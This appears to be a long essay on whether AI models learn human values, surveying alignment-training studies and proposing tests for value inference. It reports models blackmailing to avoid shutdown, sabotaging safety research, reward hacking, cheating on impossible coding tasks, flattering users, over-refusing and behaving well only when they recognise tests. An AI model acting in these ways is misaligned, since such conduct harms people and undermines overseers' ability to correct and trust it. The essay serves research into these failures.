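Anthropic had a similar problem with its own models. In earlier research, it found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to fix this in Claude Sonnet 4 using different kinds of training data. They measured how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas:

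| Added training data | Amount (tokens) | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Correct conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Correct conduct with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| More correct conduct with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests. In one example, an AI has to assess a fishing boat's damaged propeller while staff emails suggest sabotaging a rival system. The AI behaved properly in every example, but the training lowered the model's misconduct by only seven points.

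The researchers then had Claude write new responses with extra instructions, such as opposing deception and admitting uncertainty about the right course of action. They removed these instructions before training. The AI still did the right thing in the new examples, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics instead of ignoring the chance to misbehave. Training on these examples cut misconduct to about 3%.

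The advice data was much less like the tests. In each example, a user has a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The model gives careful advice, but faces no dilemma of its own and takes no actions. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice still matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests.

The advice also reduced misbehaviour in a separate automated audit covering a wider range of situations. Training on test-like dilemmas had improved test scores without reducing misbehaviour in that audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes a model's problems harder to detect without removing most of them.

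Anthropic trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which weren't trained on those dilemmas. These models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is less reliable than the experiments on Sonnet 4. Still, the result is what we would expect if Sonnet 4.5 had learned how to behave in a particular type of story.

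Training on stories can also affect behavior the stories don't cover. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on fiction about admirable AIs and documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

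Kutasov and colleagues don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also have no systematic evidence about how well the methods work as models become more capable.

### Training on health conversations

OpenAI's study of beneficial traits gives the broadest evidence that good behaviour can spread. Jagadeesh and colleagues chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote conversations that test these traits in 12 domains, such as law, education and engineering. In one conversation, a warehouse director wants the lights on 620 robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, which would require a risky software update. A good response is to suggest a safer way to make the lights look brighter, or to update only a few robots and explain the remaining risk.

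The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. They compared it with a baseline model trained with the same amount of compute but without the conversations. The new model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The benchmarks, which other researchers had built for other purposes, covered subjects including deception, cheating, safety and health. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

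A further experiment used only health conversations for the 5%. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 benchmarks outside health. On impossible programming tasks, where a model can score well only by cheating, its score for good conduct rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Transfer also worked in the other direction, as a model trained on the traits without any health or science conversations still gave better answers on health.

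These results are hard to explain if training only teaches special cases. If a model had learned only rules about medicine, we wouldn't expect it to cheat less at programming. The researchers acknowledge that some of the benchmarks may still share features with the training data. For example, both a medical conversation and a programming task can test whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. They see this overlap as part of the explanation, since a few broad tendencies may affect behaviour on many tests.

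Jagadeesh and colleagues found that training a model on the traits improved its scores on seven of ten benchmarks. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, the model didn't improve significantly on any of the ten. This baseline received as much reinforcement learning as the other models, so the gains depended on rewarding the intended behaviour and can't be explained by more practice or more varied scenarios.

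Part of the improvement could come from the trained model refusing more requests out of caution. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But in cases that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 benchmarks.

The trained model may also have become better at recognising tests. To check this, the researchers looked separately at 16 benchmarks based on real user conversations. The trained model did better on 14 of them, with an average improvement of 3.6 points across the 16. Combined with the overall average, this implies an average improvement of about 11.5 points on the other 37 benchmarks. The real conversations may have left less room for improvement, but the difference is a reason not to assume that the full gain would appear in ordinary use.

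### How bad behaviour spreads

Researchers first found this kind of spread with bad behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow form of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also start giving harmful advice or deceiving people.

Jagadeesh and colleagues reproduced this with bad medical advice. They fine-tuned one model that had received no reinforcement learning and another that had already been trained on beneficial traits. Both became worse at answering health questions. On a general test of misalignment, the first model's score fell by 0.36 and the second's by only 0.08. This suggests that good behaviour can become harder to undo. But other types of reinforcement learning might have protected the first model too, since it had received none.

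Training meant to improve capabilities can also cause this problem. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models read about ways to cheat their reward, then went through reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. At about the same point in training that the models learned to cheat, they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. Training on a flawed test of computer code could therefore also teach a model to misbehave in situations unrelated to that test.

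Researchers often explain these effects in terms of characters, or personas. A base model can continue text by many kinds of people, and later training makes it more likely to write as some of them. Insecure code is more typical of a careless or malicious programmer than of a conscientious one, so training a model to write insecure code may make it more like a careless or malicious person in general. Similarly, training a model to admit medical uncertainty may make it more like an honest adviser.

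Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this. In one of their scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The researchers think the models had not fully adopted Claude's character and, in unfamiliar situations, fell back on what they had learned from stories about AI.

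On this account, pretraining largely determines which values spread together. Honesty about medicine and honesty about code may spread together because people often describe them as parts of the same character. Values that seldom appear in text, or that text doesn't usually link to other values, would be less likely to spread with the others, and many non-obvious values are probably of this kind.

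Models can also pick up traits that nobody intended. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained versions of three families of open models on 15 qualities, such as empathy, curiosity and privacy. For each quality, they trained models to prefer an answer that expressed it over an answer to the same prompt that didn't. Training on one quality also brought out related ones and sometimes contrasting ones. Positive qualities made models safer, but all the qualities made models sound more human and become more inclined to validate and flatter users.

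The training data may explain some of these side effects. A language model had labelled the qualities, and when people checked a sample, they agreed that empathy was present in only 38% of the examples meant to express it, compared with 84% for honesty. Even an accurately labelled example can express more than one quality, as when a curious answer is also warm or flattering. OpenAI's training on beneficial traits, by contrast, reduced flattery, perhaps because its rewards specifically favoured honesty under pressure.

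### Why alignment training often generalises poorly

These results seem to conflict with a recent statement from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Part of the explanation is that the successful experiments measure improvement over a baseline, and a large improvement can leave a lot of bad behaviour. OpenAI's model trained on health conversations nearly tripled its score on impossible programming tasks, but its new score of 0.400 is far from perfect. A developer deciding whether to release a model cares more about the remaining failures than about the improvement.

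The best results also came after weaker attempts. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets, and training on examples of correct conduct did little. "Often generalizes poorly" fairly describes that attempt, and the later success with advice doesn't contradict it. Li and colleagues likewise found that documents and a modest number of examples worked better together than either did alone. This may help explain why OpenAI found in a separate study that documents about aligned AI had no detectable effect when models had to carry out tasks.

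How well the training spreads also depends on how far the new situation is from the training. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has used their methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, which behaved perfectly on the blackmail tests. Mythos 5 was presumably trained with these methods too, but it still attacked a real software project in July 2026. A long hacking exercise differs from a fictional email account in many ways, including how much work the model has already put into its task.

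There is also statistical evidence that good behaviour is not a single quality. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared many OpenAI models on a large set of alignment tests and found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between pairs of tests. A single score accounted for 28.2% of the variation in results, which is more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance but less than the roughly 71% that Ren and colleagues found for capability tests.

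The two analyses used different models and tests, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the difference is large, and a model that avoids flattery may well still cheat. We should therefore expect alignment training to produce some broad improvements but leave many gaps.

Researchers can fix some alignment failures once they know about them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, one at a time, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could improve their methods only because someone had already defined each problem and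 built a way to measure it, which nobody has done for values that people haven't yet noticed a model fails to follow.

### What the models learned and what people supplied

In all the successful experiments, people chose the desired values before training began. Li and colleagues wrote specs that explained the cheese preferences. OpenAI's researchers chose 15 traits and rewarded answers that showed them. They say these traits don't settle what values AI should have, which they consider a question for society as a whole.

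The experiment on advice shows especially clearly how much the training relied on values that people had written down. Claude answered a user's dilemma, then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution as closely as possible. Misconduct fell from 22% to about 1% with this rewriting step, but only to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left it out.

*Claude's Constitution* sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. A model that learns these values from it has learned something important, but it hasn't discovered them by observing people. These experiments are therefore stronger evidence that developers can teach models values than that models will discover values on their own.

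The models still had to infer much that their training didn't spell out. A spec can't list every choice between a cheaper and a more expensive item, so the model trained on affordability had to recognise which option fitted the value in each new domain. Sonnet 4 needed only 3 million tokens of advice to behave better in situations that the advice didn't describe. So little training is unlikely to have taught it what blackmail is and why people object to it. The training more likely drew on knowledge from pretraining, as Wentworth hoped light training would.

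These results support the view that systems learn values by predicting people, but they mostly concern values that almost everyone shares. They are also about the model's own behavior, and a model can be honest and careful while misunderstanding what a particular person wants.

A constitution could not specify whether the healthcare assistant's patient cares about explanations or about family medicine, but it could be used to teach the assistant to consider both possibilities and ask her. Two of the traits OpenAI trained, openness to correction and transparency about a model's own reasoning, should make this more likely, though the company found that recent models were still relatively weak on both. The patient could more easily correct an assistant with these traits, but she would still have to tell it which reason was hers.

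## How to test whether a method taught values or only task skill

To find out whether mathematics training teaches a model anything about people's values, researchers need to measure how well the model infers those values before and after training, and rule out other causes of any change. Most parts of this test already exist in separate studies. The test also needs to produce results that can distinguish between the four views. A general rise in the model's ability to predict people's choices wouldn't be enough, because it is consistent with all four.

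### What each view predicts

If systems learn values by predicting people, a model should get better at inferring values as it gets better at predicting human text, even without training on values. Researchers could check this by testing copies of a model saved at different stages of pretraining. Inference should improve most for common values and least for unusual ones. Mathematics training would matter less than pretraining, though it might help a model use what it had already learned. If a model kept getting better at predicting text about people but not at inferring their values, that would count against this view.

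The theorem about planners and rewards suggests a different pattern. A model should get better at forecasting how a would-be pianist spends his evenings without getting better at picking out the evenings he would call lapses, and a longer record of his behaviour shouldn't help. An assumption about his errors should help, such as that his weekend plans reflect his values better than his behaviour after work. Two copies of a model given different assumptions should draw different conclusions from the same record, much as Li and colleagues' models learned different values from identical cheese preferences after training on different documents. If a model picked out lapses in many unfamiliar domains without such help, that would suggest that pretraining can supply the assumptions.

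Defenders of narrow value learning expect that a system's weakness at inferring people's reasons will matter little once it can ask questions. Suppose one assistant guesses the patient's reason correctly 80% of the time and another only 40%. If each can ask her two questions before booking, their bookings should be about equally good. It would count against this view if the weaker assistant still did worse, or if patients approved bookings they later regretted.

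On the fourth view, recognition and inference can both improve while conduct stays the same. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the company Goodfire AI, argues that the main obstacle to alignment is not that AI systems misunderstand what their supervisors want. It argues that physics and logic give every system feedback it cannot escape, whereas human preferences shape a system only where people build them into its training. The gap between what a model can infer and what it does should therefore persist as models become more capable. If the gap shrank steadily without developers training for good conduct, that would be strong evidence against this view.

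### Separating the value from the surface pattern

The Deep Value Benchmark provides the basic design. Its examples always pair a value with the same surface pattern, and a test question then separates the two. The Deep Value Benchmark describes this perfect overlap as a worst case. Because the value and the pattern explain the examples equally well, the benchmark can measure only which one a model favors. A test of whether a model can infer the value also needs some evidence that distinguishes the two explanations.

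For example, a patient's record might contain 20 bookings. In 18 of them she chose a talkative family doctor over a rushed cardiologist, and in the other two she chose a talkative cardiologist over a rushed family doctor. Suppose patients who want explanations choose the talkative cardiologist 90% of the time, and patients who care about family medicine do so 10% of the time. Each of those two bookings then multiplies the odds that she wants explanations by nine, for a combined factor of 81. The test question now has a right answer, and a model that goes by the most common specialty will miss it.

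The test also needs patients who really care about family medicine and whose two informative bookings are with rushed family doctors. Without them, a training method could raise the score by making a model favour deep-sounding reasons for every patient's choices.

A related problem is that a model may choose an option because the model itself favours the value. To guard against this, Ashkinaze and colleagues had each value in their benchmark appear sometimes as the one the user preferred and sometimes as the one she rejected. Adjusting for each model's leanings towards particular values changed its score by only 0.3 percentage points on average. A new version should keep this precaution and also give the same questions to people, since it would be unfair to count a miss against a model when careful readers miss the same thing.

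### Measuring one method at a time

OpenAI came close to measuring a single capability method in its study of documents about aligned and misaligned AI. Researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on as many about misaligned AI, and the third on neither. They then gave all three the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but no safety training.

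The researchers tested the models repeatedly during reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The tests covered deception, sabotage of human oversight and compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, among other things. In conversation, alignment scores rose on every test except one about blackmail, although nobody had rewarded better behaviour in conversation.

This is fairly weak evidence in favour of capability methods. All three copies received the reinforcement learning, so there was no baseline to show what the same amount of other training would have done. The models may have learned to read questions more carefully or to recognise tests, and OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't control for test recognition. The tests also mostly concern how an AI should behave, not what a particular person wants.

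A compute-matched baseline would help. It starts from the same model and receives the same amount of training, but without the ingredient under study. For mathematics, one baseline could train on ordinary text. Another could work through the same problems but be rewarded for neat layout, whether or not the answers were right. Jagadeesh and colleagues similarly kept their conversations and changed what they rewarded. If the model rewarded for correct answers improved at value inference and the one rewarded for layout didn't, practice at answering questions couldn't explain the difference.

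Models given equal training can still differ in ability. The model that Jagadeesh and colleagues trained on beneficial traits also scored higher than its baseline on graduate-level science questions (76.2% compared with 71.5%) and software engineering tasks (30.5% compared with 23.4%). Some of its better conduct could therefore have come from greater capability, or the reverse. OpenAI's three copies were easier to compare with each other because they had similar scores in science and programming.

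### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers test a model on patients who want explanations, then give one copy mathematics training and another the baseline training. The table shows how often each model predicts the patient's choice correctly, with two possible outcomes of the mathematics training:

| Model | Value and surface pattern agree | Value and surface pattern conflict | Value named |
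|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 35% | 94% |
| After baseline training | 91% | 36% | 94% |
| After mathematics training, outcome A | 95% | 35% | 96% |
| After mathematics training, outcome B | 95% | 65% | 96% |

In outcome A, the model has gained task skill. It makes fewer mistakes on easy questions, but it is no better at finding the patient's reason when the surface pattern suggests something else. In outcome B, it appears to have become better at inferring values. The baseline rose by only one point, so the mathematics training accounts for about 29 of the 30 points.

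An ordinary test could easily miss this difference. If the value and the surface pattern agreed on 95% of the test's questions, the model would score 92.0% in outcome A and 93.5% in outcome B.

A simple calculation shows what changed inside these scores. Suppose the model follows the value on a share v of the questions, follows the surface pattern on a share s, and guesses at random on the remaining share g. Then

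score when they agree = v + s + g/2

score when they conflict = v + g/2

Before training, the model guesses on 20% of questions, follows the value on 25% and follows the surface pattern on 55%. In outcome A, it guesses on 10%, follows the value on 30% and follows the surface pattern on 60%. The model has become more consistent, but it still follows the surface pattern twice as often as the value. In outcome B, it also guesses on 10%, but it follows the value on 60% and the surface pattern on 30%.

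The patients who care about family medicine provide a further check. Say the model got 80% of their conflict questions right before training. If training only made it favour explanations, that score would fall by about as much as the other score rose, to roughly 50%. If the score stays near 80%, the model has learned to tell the two kinds of patient apart, and outcome B is value inference.

Researchers would need many conflict questions to distinguish a real difference between models from chance. With 100 independent questions, two models with the same true rate of 35% could easily score up to 13 points apart. With the 1,302 questions that Ashkinaze and colleagues used in their follow-up experiments, that gap would be less than four points.

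### Locating the failure

The last column of the table covers questions in which the researchers tell the model that the patient wants her options explained, show it no bookings, and ask which doctor she would choose. A model that failed these questions wouldn't recognise the value even in a plain description. The invented model gets 94% of them right before training, so a failure to recognise the value can't explain its 35% on conflict questions.

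Two intermediate conditions can narrow down that cause. In the first, the model sees the bookings and is told to follow her values, but not what those values are. If its score rose to 90%, the model could already infer the value but hadn't been following it. In the second, the model sees the bookings and is told the value. A low score would mean that the model follows the surface pattern even when it has been told the value.

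When researchers name a value, a model's answers may change without improving. The October 2026 survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that models may respond to a label with a stereotype. If told that a patient values tradition, a model might recommend the oldest doctor on the list, though most people who value tradition wouldn't want that. The survey recommends checking whether the label brings the model's answers closer to those of people who fit the description.

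The model doesn't have to do anything for the patient in any of these conditions. A test of how it acts needs cases where good conduct lowers its task score, for much the same reason that a test of inference needs conflict questions. If the talkative doctor also has an empty slot, an assistant trying to help the patient and one trying only to score well for filling slots will make the same booking.

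Researchers could therefore instruct the assistant to respect patients' wishes, score it on the slots it fills, and vary which doctors are free. They should count only cases in which the model, when asked separately, correctly identifies what the patient wants. Suppose a patient wants the talkative doctor, and the model books that doctor 92% of the time when no slot is left empty but 40% of the time when one is. If mathematics training raised the model's inference score from 35% to 65% and left that 40% unchanged, the result would fit the fourth view. Researchers could then increase the number of empty slots from one to ten to measure how much weight the model gives to her wishes.

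In OpenAI's impossible programming tasks, an honest model has to accept a failing score. Some tasks require a program that runs faster than any program could, some require impossibly short code, and one sets an accuracy target that no honest solution can reach. These tasks measure honesty, which developers can state in advance. A test for non-obvious values has to combine this kind of penalty with something the model must first work out for itself.

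### Choosing the answer key

In a simulated record, researchers know the patient's reason because they invented it, but with real people they need another standard for the right answer.

Researchers could ask experts to write criteria before any model answers, and other researchers could apply the same criteria years later. But scores on MoReBench changed greatly when other researchers rewrote its criteria, and a panel of philosophers can't know whether a particular patient cares about explanations or family medicine. Expert criteria are better suited to values that almost everyone shares.

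A person's later choices are at least evidence about that person, and they are easy to collect. However, Ren and colleagues point out that choices may rest on misinformation, and that people often regret them the next day. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* adds that engaging with something is different from endorsing it, and that people can't pick an option nobody offered them. An assistant can also influence the choices used to test it. If it suggests only family doctors, a patient will mostly book family doctors, and her record will seem to confirm that the suggestions were right. To prevent this, researchers could randomize which doctors the assistant suggests.

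The remaining option is her considered judgement. Researchers could show the patient her own record, let her talk to people with similar illnesses, and ask her a week later what she wants the assistant to go by. This comes closest to what matters for non-obvious values, because she can disown both her habits and her first answer. But it is expensive, and her answer may depend on how the researchers word the question. A week's thought can also only approximate the preferences she would have under ideal conditions, which Ren and colleagues regard as impossible to compute in practice.

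Researchers can test a model against people's later choices or their considered judgements, and these standards are most informative where they disagree. If a model can predict which cigarettes a smoker will buy, but can't predict what he says about smoking after a month's reflection, it has learned his habits rather than his values. Researchers could use later choices for most questions and collect considered judgements for a smaller set where the two seem likely to differ.

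### Predicting what people conclude after thinking

Whether a small set of considered judgements would be enough depends partly on how well quick answers predict slow ones. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. In one of their examples, a student is looking for video lectures on a website that learns mostly from quick reactions such as clicks. The student would rather have recommendations from someone who had checked the lectures against their sources.

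The researchers collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people on two tasks. One required rough estimation, such as judging whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. The other asked whether statements by American politicians were true, and allowed people to search the web. People stated a probability and could revise it twice as they got more time. They had 15 seconds, then another minute, then three minutes more for the estimates, and 30 seconds, then 90, then six minutes for the political statements.

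Algorithms then had to predict the final answers. The measure was the average squared difference between the predicted and actual probabilities, so lower is better. If someone ended at 80% and an algorithm predicted 50%, for instance, the squared error would be 0.09. The last column shows results when the researchers hid the slow judgements for 97% of the cases in the training data:

| Task | Always predicting 50% | Best algorithm | Best algorithm with few slow judgements |
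|---|---|---|---|
| Rough estimates | 0.138 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Political statements | 0.137 | 0.123 | 0.127 |

Compared with always predicting 50%, the best algorithms reduced the error by only 29% on the estimates and 10% on the political statements. But they kept about two thirds of that improvement when they had very few slow judgements to learn from, which suggests that quick answers can sometimes stand in for slow ones.

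Evans and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their data. People's quick and slow answers were too similar, so the experiment provided little evidence about cases where thinking changes someone's mind. Differences between individuals were hard to distinguish from noise. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms to learn much from the wording, though today's language models would largely avoid this problem.

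Both tasks also had factual answers, whereas questions about values may not. Even on these tasks, knowing the correct answers was not enough to predict what people would conclude. A hypothetical algorithm that was given every correct answer, and predicted that people would end up certain of it, did worse than always predicting 50%. Similarly, a model could have excellent views on ethics and still be wrong about what a particular person will think after reflection.

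Evans and colleagues recommend tasks that need more thought and allow richer answers, including some in which people judge by their own interests. They tried this by asking researchers how useful machine learning papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

An experiment on values could follow the same plan over a longer period. People might say how much of their income they want to give to strangers, then answer again after a month of reading and discussion. If 80% of them kept their first answer, a model could predict the second answer correctly 80% of the time by repeating the first. Researchers should report separately how well the model does on people who changed their minds. Those people play the same role as the conflict questions, with their first answer as the surface pattern.

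*Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page by Ought, the research organisation that worked with Evans, connects this problem to a plan for AI safety. Developers would train fast systems to predict the judgements people reach with more and more assistance, which resembles Christiano's idea of bootstrapping. The plan depends on systems making accurate predictions in cases where people have changed their minds, and the 2018 experiment had too few of those cases to test whether they can.

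### Why accurate prediction is not enough

A model might accurately predict a patient's considered judgements and still misrepresent her values. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* calls predictive fit "necessary but not sufficient" when a system summarises people's choices as a set of underlying values. The paper proposes two checks besides testing an inferred value on new questions and asking people about its label.

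One way to check an inferred value is to repeat the analysis on different samples of the data. If half of a patient's bookings suggest that she wants explanations and the other half suggest that she likes older doctors, neither conclusion is reliable. Another is to see whether adding the inferred value improves predictions based on simple facts, such as her age and country, or on a few of her earlier answers.

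A stable surface pattern can pass for a value if the only tests are whether it holds across both halves of a person's record and whether it predicts her choices better than her demographics do. Suppose a patient prefers talkative doctors, and all the doctors she has booked practise family medicine. A method that wrongly inferred that she values the specialty would pass both tests, because the specialty is the same in each half of her record and predicts her bookings better than her age does. New questions would expose the mistake only if they included a conflict between the two traits, such as a talkative cardiologist. Asking her why she chose her doctors might expose it sooner.

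The survey also shows how averages can hide errors. For example, if 80% of patients in one group want explanations and 20% in an equally large group do, a model that swaps the two groups' preferences will still correctly predict that half of all patients want explanations. Researchers therefore need to report results for each group, and for each person if the assistant serves individuals.

A model could predict people's answers perfectly without having found their reasons. If the reasons matter, researchers also have to collect them and compare them with the ones the model gives.

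### What behavioural tests cannot settle

A model may behave well because it recognises a test. This matters most when testing whether a model acts on a value, because a model that behaves well only when a situation looks like a test will look the same as one that always behaves well. It matters less when testing whether a model can infer a value, since a model that recognises the test still has to work out the patient's reason.

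If a model behaves properly in all 1,000 runs of the booking test, the standard 95% upper limit on its rate of misconduct is about 0.3%. But if the model recognised 900 of the runs as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of its values, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3%. Researchers can't simply exclude the 900 runs, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

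A baseline doesn't solve this problem either. Mathematics training might make a model better than the baseline at noticing that a scenario is artificial. The trained model would then behave better in the test, even if its values hadn't changed. Jagadeesh and colleagues used real conversations for some of their tests, which makes this explanation less likely, but they accept that it is still possible.

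Values on which people haven't made up their minds are hard to test for a different reason, because there is no correct answer to compare against. Researchers can at least find out where this happens by randomly assigning similar people to one of two equally fair courses of reading and discussion. For example, both courses could be about giving to strangers, with one starting with a famine and the other with household budgets. If one group settled on giving 15% of its income and the other on 5%, part of each answer would come from the order of the material.

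A model that predicted both figures would understand very well how people deliberate. The test could also check whether the model tells a user that her answer may depend on what she reads first. But no score could show which figure the model should act on. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* notes that an accurate account of people's beliefs does not settle what a system should do with them.
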